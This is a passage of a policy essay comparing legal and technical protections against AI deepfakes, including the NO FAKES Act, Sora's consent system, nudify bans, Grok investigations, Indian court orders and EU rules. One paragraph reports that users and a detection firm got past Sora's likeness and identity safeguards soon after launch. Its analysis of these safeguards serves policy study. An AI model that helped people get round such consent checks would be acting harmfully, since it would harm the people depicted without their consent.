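There are good reasons not to close the gap by law. Platforms would have to scan every face in every upload, and software cannot reliably tell which matches are synthetic and unauthorised. Under the bill, platforms otherwise have no duty to monitor, and voluntarily using a removal tool doesn't by itself give them knowledge of a violation. YouTube could therefore keep matching faces for people who enrol without taking on extra liability. For now, it seems right for the law to require only the searches that software does reliably, and for platforms to be free to offer face matching to people who ask for it.

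The duty is much narrower than Inserra (2026) suggests in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, which describes it as "broad content filters" for all current and future material containing the replica. A more convincing objection is that one unreviewed complaint can block a file for everyone. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed automatic blocking where the platform need not judge legality for itself, whereas a block under the NO FAKES Act rests on the complainant's word.

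The committee may have accidentally made this worse. It changed "unauthorized digital replica" to "unauthorized use of a digital replica" throughout the bill, which is more accurate, because the same video can be lawful on an advertiser's account and unlawful on a scammer's. But the fingerprint clause now refers to the fingerprint of a use, and only files have fingerprints. If a scammer copies a licensed advertisement and the actor complains, the platform's software will also flag the advertiser's next upload of the same file. It would also flag a journalist who posts the whole fake to debunk it. It isn't clear that either could send a counter-notice, since the complaint was not about their upload. The bill also has no rule for deleting a fingerprint after a successful objection.

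### One parody and the platform's bill

Someone might make a realistic video of a senator endorsing a ridiculous product, as a joke about her donors, and label it as AI. If the senator thinks the video is a smear, she can send a takedown notice honestly stating that she doesn't regard it as satire. The label wouldn't help the maker in court, because disclosing the use of AI is no defence under the bill. The maker could defend the video as satire, if a judge agreed that it was.

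The platform has to act before any judge does, and its costs look like this.

| | It removes the video | It keeps the video up |
|---|---|---|
| If a court would call it satire | It loses a little advertising revenue | It owes the senator nothing but normally pays its own lawyers |
| If a court would not | It owes nothing | It owes at least $25,000 and her lawyers' fees |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that she sues over a video left online, a 20% chance that she wins if she sues, and a $200,000 legal bill for each side. These figures are guesses. The platform's expected cost of keeping the video up is then $24,500, made up of $20,000 for the 10% chance of paying its own lawyers and $4,500 for the 2% chance of paying another $225,000. A video would probably need several million views to earn the platform that much.

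Mullin says platforms would remove satire because of the $750,000 maximum. The maximum does matter, because the lower figure is only for platforms that have made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules, which include removing what a valid notice identifies. A platform that regularly refused notices because it judged the videos to be satire might have to argue that it qualified for the lower figure. If it lost, the expected cost in the example would rise from $24,500 to $39,000. Its own lawyers would still account for about half of that, compared with over four-fifths of the $24,500.

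Under the bill, a platform with a registered agent owes only actual damages if it had an "objectively reasonable belief" that the item "does not qualify as a digital replica". This would limit the liability of a platform that left up a fake interview it reasonably believed was real. It would not help with the parody, which everyone agrees is a replica, because this limit doesn't cover a reasonable belief that the video was satire or that the senator had agreed to it.

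Extending it to the exclusions would be an easy amendment and would remove the threat of $750,000, but on these figures it would save a platform that already qualified for the lower rate only $500 per video. Changing the rule on legal fees would save more. A successful plaintiff always recovers reasonable fees, while a successful defendant recovers them only if the case was not brought in good faith. If the loser paid in every case, the platform's expected cost would fall to $8,500. That rule would deter many ordinary victims from suing, so Congress might apply it only to suits by candidates and people in office.

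YouTube currently rejects some likeness requests on grounds of satire and public interest, with little legal risk. The bill would make each refusal legally riskier. Political parody on YouTube may well have a harder time under the bill than under the current policy, even though the bill expressly protects parody and the policy only promises to consider it.

### Campaign advertisements

The bill exempts several uses. A replica can appear in a genuine news, public affairs or sports report if it is relevant to the subject. It can also appear in a documentary or biographical work that isn't presented as authentic footage, and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" that is consistent with the public interest. Fleeting uses are exempt too. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

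Inserra objects that the list is closed, so it could leave out speech that the First Amendment protects, and that "bona fide" and "public interest" are limits not found in the First Amendment. The Copyright Office preferred flexible factors in order to avoid the first problem. A court could still refuse to apply the law where the Constitution forbids it, but a moderator handling takedown notices will look at the list.

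Real cases arose in the 2026 midterm campaign. At the committee's June meeting, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the law was needed to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking Becca Balint, who represents Vermont in the House. Inserra reports that Welch said the advertisement "was not satire". He may have been right, but an attack on a politician's record is criticism even when it isn't funny, and criticism is also on the list. If a sponsor expects the bill to cover such an advertisement, platforms' lawyers will have to expect the same.

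An earlier advertisement is an even harder case. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a realistic AI video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, speaking a sentence about the government shutdown. He had said those words to a news site, but not on camera. The video is plainly a replica under the bill, because he never gave that performance, but it is also plainly political criticism. Schumer could argue that inventing his face and tone of voice is not "bona fide" criticism, while the committee could argue that it quoted him accurately. The news exemption would let a television report about the dispute show the clip, but it probably wouldn't cover the advertisement itself. Whether the bill allowed the advertisement would depend on the meaning of "bona fide", which the bill doesn't define.

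Courts have protected this kind of speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, in a case brought by Christopher Kohls, who had cloned Kamala Harris's voice for a mock campaign advertisement. Makers of political replicas could reasonably hope to win under the NO FAKES Act as well, but their videos might not be restored in time for an election. Election day in 2026 was 3 November. A platform that received a counter-notice after 20 October could not have restored the video before people voted without giving up its safe harbour, even if the video was obviously a joke.

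Supporters of the bill can answer that a convincing fake in the last week of a campaign also does irreversible damage. That is true, and it is the best reason for fast removal. The argument would be stronger if the bill required platforms to distinguish a fabricated confession from an obvious skit and gave them some protection for trying.

### The case for the bill and Senator Cruz's objection

The bill has unusually wide support. S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition that spans Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, and ArcaMax lists YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the supporters. The bill would give performers a right to consent that doesn't depend on which state they live in. In *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, the RIAA, the record labels' trade body, says it supports the bill because it would protect every American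 and not just celebrities, expressly protect news and satire, and reduce litigation for platforms that remove replicas promptly.

The bill would also let labels seek removal of a song for the imitation itself, though the RIAA says this less plainly. Under the bill, Universal could have sent a notice about "Heart on My Sleeve" without relying on a producer's tag. YouTube probably supports it for practical reasons. YouTube already removes replicas on request and searches for them with better technology than the bill requires, so it would gain a safe harbour for work it mostly does already, while its smaller competitors would have to start doing that work.

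The opponents also come from both left and right. The EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the free-market R Street Institute, among others, signed the letter that Mullin describes. They argue that the bill would extend the worst features of copyright takedowns to a much wider range of speech, and they want Congress to look at existing remedies first. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, also complains about over-removal and calls the counter-notice system "unworkable". It adds, fairly, that the bill doesn't deliver the single national standard its sponsors promised, because so many state laws would survive.

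Some of the criticism goes too far. Inserra cites an industry estimate that a service could owe more than $1 billion over roughly 1,300 uploads, which is right only if the service made no good-faith effort and pays the maximum on every upload. The clause on tools covers those aimed at specifically identified people. A general photo animator isn't covered unless somebody markets it that way, so Inserra overstates the clause when he suggests that anyone in an old photograph could shut one down. His point about the platform's incentives is much stronger, and the evidence on copyright takedowns supports it.

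The White House's legislative framework for AI, which both sides can cite, recommends a federal replica law with clear exceptions for parody, satire and news. The next sentence, as quoted by RIAA, calls on Congress to stop people from abusing such a law "to stifle free speech online".

On 30 September 2026 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and had let the bill through in June, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relying on Politico, reports that he asked whether the law might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on the text. He reportedly objected again on 17 November.

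Blackburn replied that the bill doesn't threaten free speech and is aimed at online scams that would be illegal offline. That describes the slimming-pill seller well, but it doesn't answer the question about The Onion, since the same notice can be used against both. Coons defended the process, calling the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" after its hearings and committee work. Cruz pointed to his own TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only major AI law of this Congress. His concern for uploaders is a little surprising because his law gives them no counter-notice, though its subject matter leaves much less room for satire.

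The quarrel between the two senators may matter as much as the dispute over speech. Raw Story traces the quarrel to the collapse in 2025 of a deal to stop states from regulating AI, and reports that a plan to pass the NO FAKES Act as part of a larger AI package failed over the summer. If the Senate and the House have not both passed the bill when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce a fifth version.

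## Protection that does not depend on finding uploads

Notices, hash matching and likeness detection work only when there is a file on a platform that answers complaints. A cloned voice on the telephone leaves no such file, a fake sent in a private message may reach one person and disappear, and some websites ignore every complaint. Other protections target the tool that makes the replica, the person who posts it, the advertisement that carries it or the payment the fraudster wants.

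### Calls, quick fakes and offshore sites

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake, and the employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers. Because the fakes appeared in a video call, no platform had an upload to check.

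In the same month, two days before New Hampshire's primary, thousands of voters in the state received a call in Joe Biden's cloned voice telling them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission soon confirmed that its limits on "artificial" voices in automated calls cover AI-generated voices. It fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million that September, eight months after the primary.

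Official figures measure impersonation fraud better than they measure the role of cloned voices in it. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to imposter scams in 2024, according to the FTC. Among people aged 60 and over who each lost more than $100,000 to impersonators, total losses rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, but those complaints cover every kind of AI-assisted fraud. Victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned, and many never report the crime.

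The best defences against these calls have little to do with likeness. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word, and a company can require staff to ring back on a known number before sending money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The victim doesn't have to prove that the voice was synthetic. These measures help the person whose voice the fraudster copied only by making the fraud less profitable.

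Finding a fake does not get it removed if the website hosting it ignores complaints. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online. For 22, a page with their name and biography linked to a tool for making such images. Search results for 26 still pointed to domains that had already gone, for example after a seizure, so the paper recommends that search engines drop seized domains automatically.

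### Asking for consent before the replica exists

A company that runs a generator can refuse to make a replica until the person agrees. OpenAI tried this with Sora, an app that turned written prompts into video with sound. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), a person first recorded a short clip of their face and voice, which was also used to check their identity. They then chose who could use their likeness, could see every video made with it, including other people's drafts, and could withdraw permission later. Sora was not supposed to make replicas of living people who had not enrolled, whereas YouTube's enrolment helps people find replicas after publication.

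Users got around the rule almost immediately, making videos that imitated the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. On 20 October 2025, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and so has an interest in such findings, reported getting past the identity check within a day with fakes of well-known people.

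OpenAI gave dead people weaker protection. It let anyone depict historical figures, and users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams, whose daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending them to her. OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and let the representatives of other public figures ask for the same. Living people therefore had to opt in before anyone could use their likeness, while the families of the dead had to object. OpenAI defended the difference by citing the free-speech interest in depicting historical figures. That interest is real, but the videos that upset the families seem to have done little to serve it.

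OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 because it used too much computing power, not because of consent, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Sora might return. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), OpenAI was negotiating to pass it to a film-technology start-up, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the files needed to run it. A new operator would have to decide whether to rebuild the consent system, since no general law required OpenAI to build it.

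Other generators have much weaker consent checks. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed. Lovo, the company that Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued, was among the four. Users typically only had to tick a box to claim the right to clone the voice.

Consent checks fail once a model can be downloaded, because the user runs it on their own computer, where no company sees the request, and can remove any safeguard that came with it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for imitating particular people in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Some were trained on only about 20 pictures of the person. Civitai, a large site for sharing such models, banned those depicting real people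 in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made them harder to find but did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### Duties on the makers of tools

A law can also make toolmakers responsible for what their tools produce. The NO FAKES Act would do so for tools made to replicate specific people, and authorities have already begun acting against "nudify" services. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites, which had drawn 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000. The suit helped, but new sites can open much faster than a court case can finish.

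Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, such as training to refuse these requests and software that detects abuse. As in the United States, an edit that puts someone in a bikini probably falls outside the ban, because the text covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity.

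*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on the ban's first day. The one that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested all ten with an AI-made picture of a woman. Eight removed clothing and six undressed her fully without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), and the only consent check was a box to tick. The sites had 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

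One day is too short to judge a ban, but the Estonian case suggests it will work against operators with a company, staff or a bank account in Europe, because they have something to lose. To stop other operators, regulators will have to put pressure on the businesses that bring customers and money to the sites. The European Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they keep nudify tools from spreading, and Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to have their own legal duties.

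### Regulators and Grok

Grok caused the same problem, but it was run by a large company that regulators could easily find. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok in public replies to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

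Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in the second week of January, and both restored it after assurances from X. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and three days later X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

Public pressure brought a promise within days, but it did not solve the problem. The Grok study by Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised images of real people in conversations from after X's announcement. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the service.

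The formal cases have not yet produced a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update on 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut X off. But the case covers only X, where the images appeared. When it began, British law did not let Ofcom investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

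The Commission's case was also unresolved in early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She doubts that Europe needs new bans more than it needs to enforce its existing rules. The nudify ban does add something, because it applies to small toolmakers that the risk-assessment duty never covered. But her point is strong on Grok, because regulators already had the power to act and X had still not received a decision eleven months later.

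### Court orders against unknown posters

A person who cannot wait for a regulator can go to court, even without knowing who made the fake. Celebrities in India now do this routinely. The plaintiff sues "Ashok Kumar", the Indian equivalent of John Doe, along with any accounts and platforms that can be named. In Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), from 23 November, the defendants include a Facebook account called Cricket Zone. In the same court's *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026), a heart surgeon and his hospital company sued several Facebook pages whose addresses the court papers list as "N/A".

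An interim order can come quickly because the judge usually hears only the plaintiff. In September 2025 the Delhi court gave Google and shopping sites 72 hours to remove links listed by the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, and told them to hand over what they knew about the people behind the links. Many orders also let the plaintiff report new links without another full hearing, which comes closer to staydown than anything in section 512. Since February 2026 Indian rules have given platforms three hours to act on a court order. Final judgments take longer. Shetty filed his case in 2024, and the court decided it on 5 October 2026.

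The orders cover more than AI replicas. One for the retired cricketer Yuvraj Singh covered deepfakes, fake posts and unauthorised merchandise, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi HC Shields Yuvraj Singh from AI Deepfakes*. The court has also protected politicians. In July it restrained misuse of the identity of Ravi Kishan, an actor and member of parliament for the ruling party, according to *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Ravi Kishan's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026). In October the actress Kangana Ranaut, who sits for the same party, won an order that also covered false quotations, according to *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026).

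A fabricated quotation can do serious harm, but inventing absurd words for politicians is also an old form of satire. A court has to tell the two apart, and an anonymous satirist who isn't there can't explain the joke. Judges can wait to hear from the other side before deciding. In 2024 the Delhi court protected the actor Jackie Shroff against merchandise and AI chatbots, but it would not order the removal of a YouTuber's comic video of him before hearing from its maker.

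The other objection is cost. The Delhi High Court takes civil claims at first instance only if they are worth more than 20 million rupees, which is over $200,000, and the plaintiff has to pay lawyers and court fees. A student suing over a fake nude would have to start in a lower court. Judges have also grown impatient with celebrities who sue before complaining to the platform. In late 2025 the Delhi court told the actor Ajay Devgn that he should have complained first, and in other cases it ordered platforms to treat the lawsuit as a complaint and answer it within days.

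### The EU's general complaint procedure

In Europe, the Digital Services Act already provides a complaint procedure that isn't modelled on copyright. It covers any illegal content and gives the complainant and the uploader nearly the same rights.

1. Anyone can send a hosting service a notice that explains why something is illegal and where it is, with their name and email address and a good-faith statement.
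2. If the service removes or restricts the material, it must give the uploader its reasons, including whether it used automated tools and how to object. It may name the complainant only where that is strictly necessary.
3. Either side can appeal to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Software alone may not decide the appeal.
4. Either side can then go to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The user pays little or nothing, and the decision isn't binding.

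A woman can therefore appeal if the platform refuses her complaint, which section 512 does not allow. Nobody has to give an opponent their home address or sue to keep a video down. Platforms must also suspend people who repeatedly post plainly illegal material, and stop processing notices from people who repeatedly send plainly unfounded ones.

Satire is safer under this procedure than it would be under the NO FAKES Act. A notice gives the platform knowledge of illegal content, and so puts its legal protection at risk, only if a careful reader could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A platform can therefore usually leave a labelled parody up when a politician complains about it.

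The procedure has weaknesses too. It sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas American and now British rules require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. Small platforms are exempt from the appeal stages. The Act also doesn't define what is illegal, so a Danish complainant would have a much clearer case if Denmark's proposed right were in force. According to the Commission, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People probably take only their strongest grievances that far, so this figure, like YouTube's dispute figures, doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate.

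### Labels on deepfakes

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, whether or not the person depicted consented. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil them. Companies that provide generators must also mark their output in a form that software can read. For generators already on the market by August, that duty began on 2 December, the same day as the nudify ban.

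Labels interfere with speech much less than removal does, and they could help moderators tell synthetic videos from real ones. But the disclosure duty exempts people acting privately, such as a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate, and fraudsters will ignore it. Free tools could remove the Sora app's visible watermark within days of its launch. A label also doesn't address the lack of consent, since a fake nude marked as AI is still humiliating.

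### Checking advertisements before they run

Fraudulent advertisements are easier to control than ordinary posts, because the platform reviews each one, takes payment for it and has an account to investigate. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition to detect fake celebrity endorsements. When its other systems flag an advertisement showing a public figure as a possible scam, software compares the face with the person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advertisement. Meta says it deletes the face data from the comparison either way.

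This avoids much of the difficulty with YouTube's matching. Meta scans only advertisements it already suspects, so it doesn't process every bystander on the service, and a famous face next to an unknown advertiser is decent evidence by itself. In 2025 Meta extended the tool to Britain and the EU, where public figures have to opt in. By late that year it covered nearly 500,000 people, and Meta said that user reports of such advertisements had fallen by 22% in the first half of 2025. The drop is useful but modest, and Meta counted the reports itself. A local doctor whose face is used to sell fake cures may not be famous enough for Meta to include.

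The platform's own incentives may matter more than its software. In November 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta documents showed the company banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to those it was less sure about. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture. Banning an advertiser should require more certainty than stopping one advertisement, because it is a harsher step. A much weaker suspicion is enough to justify holding back a single investment pitch from a fake doctor.

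Governments can change the incentives by requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Taiwan did so in 2024. Reuters later reported that scam advertisements there fell sharply, while some fraudsters moved to countries without such a rule. Small advertisers lose some time and privacy, but hardly any lawful speech depends on advertising an investment scheme anonymously. Political advertising is the exception, since anonymous critics of a government may have good reasons to hide their identity from it.

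### Comparing the routes

The ratings here are rough judgements, and the speeds assume that somebody actually enforces the rule.

| Route | Harm it can reach | Speed | Cost to the person | Risk to lawful speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform complaints and matching | Replicas on platforms that respond | Hours to weeks | Little money, a lot of searching | High for satire, low for intimate images |
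| Consent checks in a generator | Whatever that one tool would make | Before any harm | None, or a short enrolment | Moderate, because they also block parody |
| Bans on nudify tools | New sexual fakes | Months or years | None | Low |
| Regulators' action against a large service | Fakes made or shared there | Promises in days, findings in a year or more | None | Low if confined to illegal images |
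| Court orders against unknown posters | Listed links, and sometimes new ones | Days for an interim order | High | High if nobody argues the other side |
| Digital Services Act procedure | Illegal content on services in the EU | No fixed deadline, then about 90 days for an outside body | Little or none | Lower, because both sides can appeal |
| Labels | Deception by people who obey the law | At publication | None | Low |
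| Advertisement checks | Paid scams, mostly with famous faces | Before or soon after the advertisement runs | None, or opting in | Low outside politics |
| Bank checks and refunds | Money lost to fraud, through any channel | Before payment, or days after it | None, up to a limit | None |

People mostly have little control over the protections that require the least from them. Those depicted by Grok cannot make Ofcom finish its case, and a doctor cannot make Meta doubt an advertiser. A court order is the main exception, since a judge must respond to the person who applies, but few people can afford to apply. For most others, finding the fake and complaining to a platform is still the strongest step they can take themselves, but the Hong Kong employee had no fake to find until the money was gone.
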